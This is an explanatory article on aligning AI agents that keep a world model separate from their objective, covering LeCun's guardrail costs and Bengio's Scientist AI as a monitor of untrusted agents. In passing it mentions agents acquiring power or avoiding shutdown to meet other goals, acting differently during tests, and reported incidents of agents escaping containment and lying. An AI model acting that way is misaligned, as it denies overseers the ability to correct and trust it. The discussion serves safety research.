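# Alignment of AI agents with separate world models and objectives

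## How an agent with a separate world model and objective works

An AI agent is a program that observes its environment and chooses actions. Some agents keep their knowledge in a *world model* and their aims in a separate *objective*. The world model is learned, and it predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. The objective is a function that scores the predicted states. Researchers call it a reward when the agent maximises it and a cost when the agent minimises it. At each decision, the agent searches over sequences of actions, using the world model to predict the outcome of each, and carries out the start of the sequence whose predicted outcome scores best.

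Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the physical world and use them to test actions before taking them. By the 1960s, control engineers were computing trajectories from handwritten equations of motion. In recent work, a neural network learns the model instead, often from video. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the design's best-known advocate. He described a full architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and his company, AMI Labs, now builds on it.

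The usual alternative is a *learned policy*, a network that maps observations straight to actions, with no separate search at run time. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that by the end of training, such a network must already contain a solution to every task it will meet. An *explicit planner* chooses its actions at run time by searching over candidate plans and scoring their predicted outcomes. It can therefore take on a new goal immediately, but it needs more computation for every decision, and every decision depends on the accuracy of the world model.

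### The four parts

The first component is an encoder, which turns a raw observation into a *latent state*, the vector of numbers that the world model uses to represent a situation. For example, the encoder in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) turns one camera image into 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, about 328,000 numbers in all. Training determines what the numbers encode, without anyone assigning a meaning to any one of them.

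The world model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Researchers also use the term for video generators and simulators, but LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, reserves it for predictors that take an action as input. Planning requires this input because a model without it can forecast events but cannot compare the outcomes of different actions.

The objective gives each predicted state a single numerical score. In many experiments, this score is the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of an image of the goal. The planner proposes action sequences and compares their scores.

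A world model that predicts the next camera frame uses much of its capacity on details that no plan depends on. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who must anticipate other cars but doesn't need to know the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts latent states instead of pixels. One encoder produces a latent state for the present observation and another does so for a later one. A predictor learns to compute the later state from the earlier one and, in a world model for planning, from the action taken in between. This training has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoders give every observation the same vector, so the prediction error is zero but the representation is useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes methods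 that prevent collapse by making the latent states carry as much information as possible. An encoder may still discard something small that matters, and no objective can penalise what the latent state leaves out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists thin obstacles and the contact between a gripper and an object among the likely losses.

### One pass of the loop

The loop that joins these components is a form of model-predictive control, a standard method in robotics and process engineering. In LeCun's version, one pass runs as follows:

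1. The encoder turns the latest observation $x$ into a latent state $s_0$.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of steps it looks ahead.
3. The world model predicts $s_1$ from $s_0$ and $a_0$, then $s_2$ from its own prediction $s_1$ and the action $a_1$, and so on up to $s_T$.
4. The objective assigns a cost to each predicted state, and the planner adds the costs up.
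5. The planner alters the sequence to lower the total and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds no further improvement.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, takes a new observation and starts again.

In symbols, the planner looks for

$$(a_0^*,\dots,a_{T-1}^*)=\underset{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t),\qquad s_0=\mathrm{Enc}(x),\quad s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$$

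where Enc is the encoder, Pred the world model and C the cost, and "arg min" denotes the action sequence for which the sum comes out smallest. LeCun gives this form for the simple case in which each action has one predictable result. In practice several states may follow from the same action, and the planner has to weigh more than one possible future.

In this formula, an action's cost depends only on the states that the model predicts will result from it. Harm that the model doesn't predict, or that the cost doesn't include, therefore has no influence on the agent's choice.

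In step 5, if the world model and the cost are both smooth functions, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, and adjust the actions accordingly. The other common technique, the cross-entropy method, searches by sampling. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), each round samples 300 candidate sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost and centres the next round of samples on those. Zhou and colleagues found that the sampling method did better in their experiments, although calculating the adjustments looks more efficient in theory.

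The agent discards most of each plan because the later steps are the least reliable. After the first step, the world model works from its own predictions, so small errors accumulate. A new observation lets it predict from real data again. How often to replan is a practical decision. The agents in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* plan 25 simulator steps at a time and make at most two plans per attempt, while the robot planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* replans after every action.

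An agent that plans only a limited number of steps ahead can miss costs that come later. For example, a plan that ends with a plate hanging over the edge of a table has not broken anything yet. Designers therefore often add a *critic*, a learned estimate of the cost or reward that will follow the planned steps. LeCun's critic learns from stored records of past states and the costs that came after them. Part of the objective is then learned, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other learned predictions. The agent knows the fixed terms in its cost without having to act in the world, but the critic has to be learned from experience. This qualifies a contrast that Dawid and LeCun (2023) draw in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* between reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial, error and reward, and a planning agent, which they describe as already knowing what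 an outcome would cost.

### A worked example

Clearing the dinner table is one of LeCun's favourite tests. LeCun says a ten-year-old can do it without practice, and he thinks current robots are far from being able to. Suppose a robot has a good world model of the task and its planner has narrowed the search to three plans: carry each dish to the kitchen, stack the dishes and carry the stacks, or sweep everything into a bin. For each plan, the world model predicts how long the job will take and how many dishes will break on average.

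| Plan | Seconds | Dishes broken | Cost if only seconds count | Cost with 100 added per broken dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry each dish | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Stack them | 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 90 |
| Sweep them into a bin | 15 | 6 | 15 | 615 |

When the objective counts only the seconds taken, the planner selects sweeping. The world model correctly predicts that this will break six dishes, but the objective gives them no weight. When the designer adds a penalty of 100 for each broken dish, the planner selects carrying, even though the world model and search procedure are unchanged.

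The planner's choice depends on the size of the penalty. It still chooses sweeping if the penalty is below about 4.5 per dish, stacking if it is between 4.5 and 40, and carrying only if it is above 40. An owner who judged a dish to be worth ten seconds of the robot's time, and set the penalty at 10, would get stacking and lose a dish at every second dinner on average.

A bad result can also come from an error in the world model, which an engineer would not find by reading the objective. Suppose the penalty stays at 100, but the world model was trained on few examples of falling dishes and predicts that sweeping will break only 0.4 dishes on average. Sweeping then has a predicted cost of 55, compared with 60 for carrying, so the robot sweeps.

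Real experiments can isolate the objective in the same way. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* keeps the encoder and the world model fixed and replaces a simple distance to the goal picture with a learned cost. The table-clearing example is simplified in that it assumes the objective can extract the number of broken dishes from a latent state, which is hard when the state consists of hundreds of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

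### Degrees of separation

Working systems differ in how fully they separate the world model from the objective. DINO-WM separates them almost completely. Its encoder is an existing image network, used unchanged, and its world model learns from recordings of past movements, without rewards or expert demonstrations. Its objective is to minimize the distance between the last predicted state and the latent state of a goal picture, which the user supplies at run time. The user can therefore give the agent a new task by changing the picture, without retraining. Zhou and colleagues tested the system on six families of tasks, including mazes, pushing an object across a table and handling rope. These tasks are narrow and have goals that a photograph can capture, unlike most of what people want from a machine.

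Other systems learn a reward, a value or a policy together with the model. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns a model whose latent states are used to predict the reward, the eventual outcome and a promising next move. At run time, a learned policy suggests moves and a search through the model refines them. MuZero therefore plans explicitly, but what its model represents depends on the reward it learned from. Zhou and colleagues object to reward prediction in world models because it ties the model to a particular task. If a designer swapped in a new objective, the latent states might lack the information needed for it.

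Agents in the Dreamer family learn largely from imagined sequences of events that their world model generates. A policy and a critic learn from these sequences, and the agent then acts by applying the policy, without searching at run time. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes an agent of this type that trains two policies with one world model. One policy learns from a reward for exploration and the other from the predicted reward for the task, and neither kind of learning changes the world model. Knowledge and aims are separate during training, but the resulting policy combines them.

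The same thing can happen to an agent that starts out as an explicit planner. Planning is slow and takes a lot of computation, so LeCun proposes training a policy to reproduce the planner's choices, which lets the agent handle familiar situations without a search. But a table-clearing robot whose policy had learned to sweep would keep sweeping after its owner corrected its cost function, until someone retrained the policy or switched the planner back on.

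Agents built on language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, do not hold knowledge and aims in separate parts. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes what such an agent has instead of a world model: facts about the world are implicit in the network's weights, descriptions of tools are in the prompt, and other pieces are in databases and in the code that runs the loop. At each call to the model, the agent has to rebuild its representation of the task, including any difference between what the user asked for and what the user meant. The paper is a conceptual analysis and reports no experiments, but its description fits how developers assemble these systems. Unlike the table-clearing robot, these agents have no single function that an engineer could edit.

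Agents built on language models can evidently plan explicitly. Upreti and colleagues cite agents that write out a plan of several steps and revise it when a step fails, and one system, SimuRA, that uses a language model to simulate candidate actions before it acts. LeCun classes language-model agents as pure action prediction, with no means of imagining the effects of their actions. This seems too broad, though most such agents have no separate objective that scores the results.

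### The question and four answers

Aligning an agent means getting it to do what people want. Researchers disagree about whether a separate world model and objective make this easier or harder. LeCun holds that the separation makes AI controllable, because designers can write both the task and the safety limits into the objective that the planner must satisfy. Some researchers would keep the world model but give it no goals, so that people could use its predictions without creating an agent that pursues goals. Others consider an explicit planner the most dangerous kind of agent, because a powerful search will find whatever plan scores best under a flawed objective, even if that plan is harmful. Still others think the danger does not depend on whether planning is explicit, because a network trained to succeed at difficult tasks may learn to plan and pursue goals within its weights.

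## The view that separate objectives make AI controllable

LeCun told an audience at Brown University in April 2026 that almost none of the agents companies are building now can predict what their actions will do. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as calling acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, says that explicit planners with objectives written by people would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on examples or ratings of good behaviour, to make it helpful and safe.

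### The modules of the architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides the agent into six modules, including the encoder, which he calls perception, and the world model. He proposes a single world model that the agent reconfigures for each task, so that knowledge from one task carries over to the next, but the agent can then plan only one task at a time. The actor searches over action sequences and holds any learned policies. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs. The configurator prepares the other modules for the current task and sets subgoals.

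The sixth module computes the cost, and it has two parts. Designers write the *intrinsic cost*, which no training can change. The other part is the trainable critic. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

$$C(s)=\sum_{i} u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_{j} v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

Here $s$ is a state, each $IC_i$ is a fixed term, each $TC_j$ is a term of the critic, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are weights. For a robot, LeCun suggests fixed terms for pain (excessive force on a joint), hunger (a low battery) and fear (extreme heat, or holding a dangerous tool). He also suggests social terms, which would make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Meta AI adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints to the list.

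LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to alter the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift towards something bad. For example, if training could adjust the cost, the easiest way to lower it might be to change the cost function rather than the world.

The weights are less secure than the terms because the configurator sets them. If it gave the term for human pain a weight of zero, the term would remain unchanged but have no effect on any plan. LeCun recognizes some of this danger. He recommends that the configurator only reweight the fixed terms, since more complex adjustments could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including those that serve as safety guardrails. However, he sets no minimum weight for a guardrail. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and does not explain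 how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an outside analysis of the paper, considers the configurator critical for alignment because people can change the agent's motives only through it.

### Where the guardrails enter

A *guardrail cost* is a fixed term in the objective, or a constraint on plans, that is meant to rule out unsafe outcomes. The 2022 paper mentions guardrails only in passing, but LeCun's later lectures give them a place of their own. In the slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun attaches the task cost to the last predicted state and guardrail costs to every predicted state along the way. With the weights from the 2022 paper, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

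$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i u_i\,G_i(s_t)$$

where each $G_i$ is a guardrail cost and $s_T$ is the state at the end of the plan.

Scoring every step matters because a plan can be dangerous even if it ends well. Suppose a kitchen robot has to put a knife in a drawer. It could carry the knife quickly past a child's face, or wait until the child has left. Both plans end with the knife in the drawer and, if all goes well, an unharmed child, so a guardrail that scored only the end would not distinguish them. Scoring each step would penalise the first plan when the blade passes the child.

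LeCun also wants guardrails at every level of a hierarchical plan. His standard example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level measures the distance to Paris and plans in large steps, such as getting to the airport. That step becomes the objective for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Each level has its own world model and guardrail costs, and higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. A guardrail at the lower level could therefore penalise stepping in front of a car, which the upper level does not represent. One at the upper level could penalise a route through a war zone long before the lower level could predict anything about it.

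When an action has several possible results, the planner can score a sample of possible futures for each plan, then choose the plan with the best average score or the least bad worst case. Planning for the worst case suits a guardrail better, because a plan can have a good average score despite a small chance of serious injury. But the number of possible futures grows quickly with the length of the plan. If each step can turn out in two ways, a plan of 20 steps has more than a million possible futures, and a sample of a few hundred may not include the rare one in which somebody is hurt.

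LeCun describes guardrails sometimes as costs that the planner minimises along with the task cost, and sometimes as constraints that the plan must satisfy. The difference affects safety because a cost can be outweighed, as happened when the robot's owner set the penalty for broken dishes too low. A constraint rules out every plan that breaches it, whatever the plan would achieve, but the agent then needs a safe default when no plan satisfies the constraints.

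### The argument for safety by design

LeCun's argument starts from the claim that an objective-driven agent can only pursue its stated objectives. He prefers writing an objective to programming behaviour directly because it takes less work and lets the agent adapt. A robot programmed to follow a set route to the sink stops when a chair is in the way, while a planner with the objective of getting the dishes into the sink looks for a way round. People can also change how the agent acts in one place, by changing its objective.

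The claim holds only for actions that come from the search. When a learned policy takes over a familiar task, guardrails influence its actions only indirectly, through the plans it learned to copy.

The claim also depends on how engineers train the modules. In LeCun's design, signals from the cost can train perception and the world model as well as guide the planner. A world model rewarded for predicting low costs as well as for accuracy might learn to predict good outcomes that never happen. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* also raises the possibility that the world model or the configurator might learn its own policies if engineers train the whole system together. Engineers can avoid both problems by training the world model only on prediction, as Zhou and colleagues did with DINO-WM.

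#### Guardrails that act at run time

LeCun's second claim is that guardrails apply to situations that nobody foresaw, because the agent evaluates the guardrails for each plan. He says fine-tuning can't do this because people can ask a language model an unlimited number of questions, and developers can train it on only some of them. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a "long tail" of prompts outside the training data, on which a system that had seemed clever suddenly produces nonsense. He is talking about wrong answers, but the point also applies to safety. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in its usual wordings may comply when someone words it strangely. A guardrail cost would score the plan's predicted outcome, such as someone being poisoned, regardless of how the request was worded.

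In the Harvard lecture LeCun also gave a mathematical argument that language models can't be controlled. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be correct only about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Neither assumption fits a system that checks its work and corrects mistakes, so this is a weak argument against current models. The long-tail argument is better because it doesn't depend on a per-token error rate.

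An objective-driven agent can still have a long-tail problem. Its world model learns from data and may predict badly in situations unlike those it was trained on. A guardrail that has to recognise a person or a poison in a latent state will probably need a learned component too. LeCun's own 2024 list of unsolved problems includes learning cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models, where the aim is to prevent bad plans in "uncertain parts of the space". He tells Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. An agent with that ability could reject plans whose results it can't foresee.

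Designs other than LeCun's also use run-time checks. Developers of language models use classifiers to block dangerous outputs, and LeCun acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He regards this as a primitive form of search. One advantage of a guardrail cost over a simple filter is that it would steer the search towards a safer plan that still does the task, instead of only stopping a bad output.

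#### Planning in place of reinforcement learning

The same reasoning lies behind LeCun's advice to researchers, given at Harvard and again at Brown, to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control. A reinforcement learner finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it. A self-driving car might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast makes it skid, while a person who understands a little physics slows down the first time. An agent with a good world model could predict the skid without having to skid first.

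LeCun keeps a small role for reinforcement learning, which he would use to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. The intrinsic cost would stay fixed, but the critic is part of the objective, so experience would still change how the agent scores its plans. After such an adjustment, the agent might behave differently than it did in earlier safety tests.

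#### No drive to dominate

LeCun's third claim is a response to the fear that intelligent machines will try to take over. In the Harvard lecture he calls this fear a mistaken projection of human nature onto machines and says that intelligence "is not correlated with a desire to dominate, even in humans". He argues that people will design the goals of these systems, and that an agent will want power only if someone builds in that desire. He tells Manyika that scientists will remain the bosses of AI systems that solve problems better than they do, much as a professor can direct a gifted doctoral student.

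LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone does not make a machine want to rule. But his critics mostly worry about power as a means. An agent that does not value power for its own sake might still acquire resources, or avoid being switched off, because doing so helps it meet another objective. LeCun has to reply that guardrails would penalize such plans enough for the agent to reject them, so his argument still depends on the guardrails.

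#### Safety through repeated engineering

LeCun expects designers to need more than one attempt to get the objectives right. He says people will solve the alignment problem by trial and error, testing systems in sandboxes, which are closed environments where mistakes do no harm. He often compares this with aviation, where engineers made aircraft reliable through long testing and redesign. He also expects progress to be gradual, with systems as intelligent as a cat or a dog coming before any that match a person, so that engineers can correct faults in weaker machines first.

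This seems to conflict with his statement in the same lecture that guardrails can make AI "safe by construction". The two are compatible if the design guarantees only that the agent pursues the objectives it has, and testing shows whether those objectives are the right ones. Safety then depends on the testing as much as on the design. Trial and error works when tests reveal failures and people survive the failures that tests miss. Researchers who expect capabilities to jump suddenly, or expect a capable agent to behave differently during tests, have reason to doubt both conditions.

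LeCun also compares designing objectives for AI to law-making, which he says is how societies already design objectives for "human and superhuman entities". The analogy supports his view that imperfect rules can improve over time. It also suggests a difficulty, because companies employ skilled people to find actions that a law permits but its drafters would have forbidden, and a powerful planner would search for such gaps automatically.

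### The guardrails LeCun has proposed

LeCun gave his most specific list in August 2025, in reply to Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI will eventually seek enough power to threaten people. Fortune (2025) reported Hinton's proposal that companies give their models "maternal instincts", so that the models would protect people as a mother protects her baby. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea, which is to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails".

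Yann LeCun considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He also wants many simpler ones. The Decoder quotes him as saying that a robot should not run people over or swing its arm around when people are nearby, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife". LeCun compares these hardwired guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

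The simple rules are much closer to something an engineer could write. The rule about the knife depends on the arm's speed, the distance to the nearest person and what the robot is holding, all of which robots can already measure or estimate in many settings. Submission to humans is much harder to reduce to a number. Two people may give conflicting orders. If one orders the robot to hurt the other, submission and empathy call for opposite actions, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each. In his critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this kind of problem unsolved.

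LeCun wants the main AI platforms to be open source, with guardrail objectives that everyone shares. But anyone who can edit an agent's code can delete a guardrail from its cost function, even one that the agent's own learning can't change. In the 2022 paper, LeCun says that the intrinsic cost should also resist outside modification, but he doesn't explain how an open system could ensure this. In the Harvard lecture, he answers the worry about malicious use by saying that the AI "police" of the good side will defeat the AI of the bad. That may be a reasonable hope, but it depends on the balance of power between users, and the architecture does nothing to ensure that the good side is stronger.

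### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman. The Paris-based company raised $1.03 billion in seed funding in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the project starts with fundamental research and will not have a product within months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). One of the company's early partners is Nabla, a health technology company, and LeCun's Brown slides name transport and defence among the possible applications, all fields in which mistakes could kill people.

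AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among the four properties of the systems it is building. As of early October 2026, it does not appear to have published a safety evaluation or a working guardrail module. Financial Express reports that the company plans to release open-source code. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a September TechCrunch article, names AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy among world model developers.

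The published experiments do not test whether a guardrail cost would keep an agent from doing harm. The Brown slides include guardrail costs in their diagrams of the planned architecture. They also present results from existing robot planners, including DINO-WM, whose only cost is the distance to the goal. DINO-WM's results are evidence that an agent can plan with a learned world model and a separate objective.

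## The view that the world model should have no goals

A world model trained only to predict can be useful before anyone gives it an objective. A doctor could ask it what a drug is likely to do, and an engineer could ask what another AI system's plan would lead to. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, thinks developers should build such a predictor first and keep goals out of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Scientist AI, which Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build.

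Bengio mainly worries that current training methods produce goals nobody chose. Language models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning can then encourage the models to seek power as a means to other goals, which also worries LeCun's critics. Bengio gives this explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which he published in September 2026 after several incidents in which AI agents escaped containment or launched cyberattacks.

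### A model that explains what people say

The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories that would explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If two theories fit the evidence equally well but differ on whether a drug is safe, the answer should reflect both. This use of "world model" is looser than LeCun's. The model works with sentences instead of latent states, and an action is included in the question as another sentence.

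Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put the idea into mathematics. Their Predictor, $Q$, estimates how probable a statement $y$ is in a context $x$:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P_0(y\mid x,\,D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ training records, and $P_0$ is the prior, which assigns probabilities before any data is seen and favours theories with short descriptions. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability after updating the prior on all the records. The paper calls a predictor honest if its answers are attempts to estimate this number, whatever effect they would have on the listener. An honest answer can still be wrong, because there may be too little data or the prior may be bad.

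To learn from human text without imitating it, the system needs to separate what people said from what is true. LawZero would label nearly every record as a communication act, meaning that a source made a claim at a certain time. Only measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as facts. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The Predictor has to explain why the society said so. One possible explanation is that the claim is true, and training forces the Predictor to give that a probability. A shared false belief explains the record better, given everything else known about the planet, so the claim gets a very low probability. Users can then ask whether a statement is true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that with today's language models they can only ask what a person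 would say.

Outside mathematics and science, however, almost all the records are communication acts, so there is little to check the factual answers against. A Predictor that had learned what well-informed people would say, rather than what is true, could explain most of the records but would fail where well-informed people are mistaken. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many claims by many people, in several languages, so what is true should be the simplest thing to learn. They treat this as an assumption that experiments must test, and accept that a network might hold knowledge it never expresses in words.

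### Keeping consequences out of training

Suppose a company trains several versions of a program that forecasts bank failures, and keeps the version whose published forecasts most often come true. A version whose forecasts frighten depositors into withdrawing their money would do well, because the withdrawals can make the banks fail. The company would have selected a program because it causes bank failures, although it only wanted accuracy.

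Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a requirement they call consequence-invariance. Developers may not reward, adjust or select a Predictor based on the effects of its answers. They train it on a fixed dataset and choose between versions using that dataset alone. The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can also add observations made after its release to the data for a later training run. The requirement would be hard for commercial developers to meet, since they routinely choose between versions of a model by seeing how users respond.

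Even so, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor})\;\le\; C\times R$$

The definition of $R$ groups Predictors by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the networks have random starting weights, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

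The paper argues that $R$ is likely to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Its example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, where the harm requires it to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. But such errors are unlikely to be independent, because a Predictor that cannot recognise slow manipulation would miss it in every conversation. The paper calls the figure illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independence.

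Without that assumption, the theorem gives no number, because nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly. Engineers can't sample random networks and count the dangerous ones either, since almost no random network predicts as well as a trained one. A search could show that $R$ is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not show that $R$ is small. The proof takes only a few lines once the reader grants that training does not strongly favour dangerous Predictors. Sceptics doubt this, so the theorem is most useful as a statement of what LawZero still has to show.

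### Checking another system's actions

The first job LawZero has in mind for the Predictor is to check the actions of AI agents that people do not fully trust. Before an agent acts, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm $H$ if the action goes ahead and if it does not. The guardrail compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{act})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{do not act}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

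where $c$ is the context. It blocks the action if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold that people have chosen.

Suppose an agent plans to update a hospital's software overnight, and the harm is a failure of the patient monitors. If the update would raise the probability of failure from 0.1% to 0.5%, $\Delta$ is about 1.6, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks it. In a second hospital, with older equipment, the same update might raise the probability from 20% to 20.4%. $\Delta$ is then only about 0.02, so the guardrail allows the update, although in both hospitals it would add four failures per thousand nights. Designers who use this rule might therefore want to limit the absolute increase as well.

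The rule also treats inaction as safe, but inaction can be harmful, as when a hospital never updates its software. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis. They also require the combined risk of the approved actions to stay within a limit, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

Bengio has given different accounts of how capable the guardrail must be. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that it must be "at least as smart as" the agent it monitors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that it needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. The two statements are compatible if predicting harm is easier than acting well. That may be true for a robot arm near a person, but it is less likely for a computer program with a hidden flaw, because finding the flaw can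 take as much skill as writing the code.

### Proving that an action is safe

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a stricter kind of check in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. None of the three needs goals. The system that proposes the actions may have goals, but people don't have to trust it.

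An AI system that controls an insulin pump might propose a dose of three units. The world model has equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin and food, with a range of values for how sensitive the patient might be to insulin. The specification requires that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in the next four hours stay below one in 10,000. The verifier calculates that the chance is at most one in 100,000 for every sensitivity in the range, so the pump delivers the dose. If the system had proposed six units and the verifier could show only that the chance was below one in 500, the pump would deliver a default dose that had already passed verification.

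The proof is only as reliable as the model. If the equations leave out exercise and the patient goes for a run, blood sugar may fall dangerously low even though the proof is correct. Designers can reduce this risk by widening the range of conditions the model allows for, and by having the pump return to the default dose when its readings differ from the model's predictions. But if the model allows for too many conditions, few doses can be proven safe, and the sensor may detect a problem only after the insulin is already in the patient's blood.

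Another problem is specifying the harm, since most harms people care about aren't numerical quantities like blood sugar. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it is "essentially impossible" to write a formula for harm in matters involving people and society. Scientist AI would instead describe the harm in ordinary language. If a description has several reasonable readings, the Predictor should spread its probability over them, and the guardrail will probably block an action that is harmful under one of them. This makes the method usable in far more situations, but it replaces a proof about the specific action with a learned estimate.

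The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to develop the tools for such proofs. The approach seems most promising where engineers already have good equations, as they do for power grids and some medical devices.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a predictor without goals, trained on a fixed dataset, can influence the world through its answers, as a published forecast of a bank failure would.

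Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the system could predict what would happen in an imaginary world where it does not exist or has no influence. It would then gain nothing from making a self-fulfilling forecast. But a bank depositor wants to know what will happen in the real world, where other depositors have also read the forecast and may act on it.

The 2026 paper therefore asks for a forecast that remains correct after people have seen it. If $q$ is the published probability, it should satisfy

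$$q=Q(y\mid x,\ \text{the system publishes } q)$$

The bank example may have two solutions. If the system publishes 2%, depositors stay calm and the probability of failure is 2%. If it publishes 80%, they panic and the probability is 80%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. In the paper's design, separate code makes the choice by following explicit rules, such as publishing the forecast with the lower predicted harm. People can inspect and change those rules, which makes them better than a preference hidden inside a network. But the system as a whole is then choosing between two futures, and whoever writes the rules has given it an objective.

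### From predictor to agent

The most common practical objection to Scientist AI is that companies and their customers want agents. Bengio proposes turning the predictor into one. A program can use the predictor to estimate the probability that each possible action will achieve the user's goal and also meet a safety goal, then choose an action that scores well. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, noted that critics had once objected to the plan because anyone with a good predictor could so easily build an agent. Bengio now considers that ease an advantage.

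The resulting agent resembles LeCun's, with the predictor in place of the world model and the two goals in place of the task cost and the guardrail cost. LeCun wants objectives to drive the whole system, while Bengio wants the part that people must trust to have no goals. Once Bengio adds goals from outside, much of the remaining disagreement is about the safety limit. LeCun would hardwire it as a cost, and Bengio would have a trained network estimate the probability of harm. Someone has to write a hardwired limit in advance, whereas a learned estimate can cover harms that nobody listed but will sometimes be wrong.

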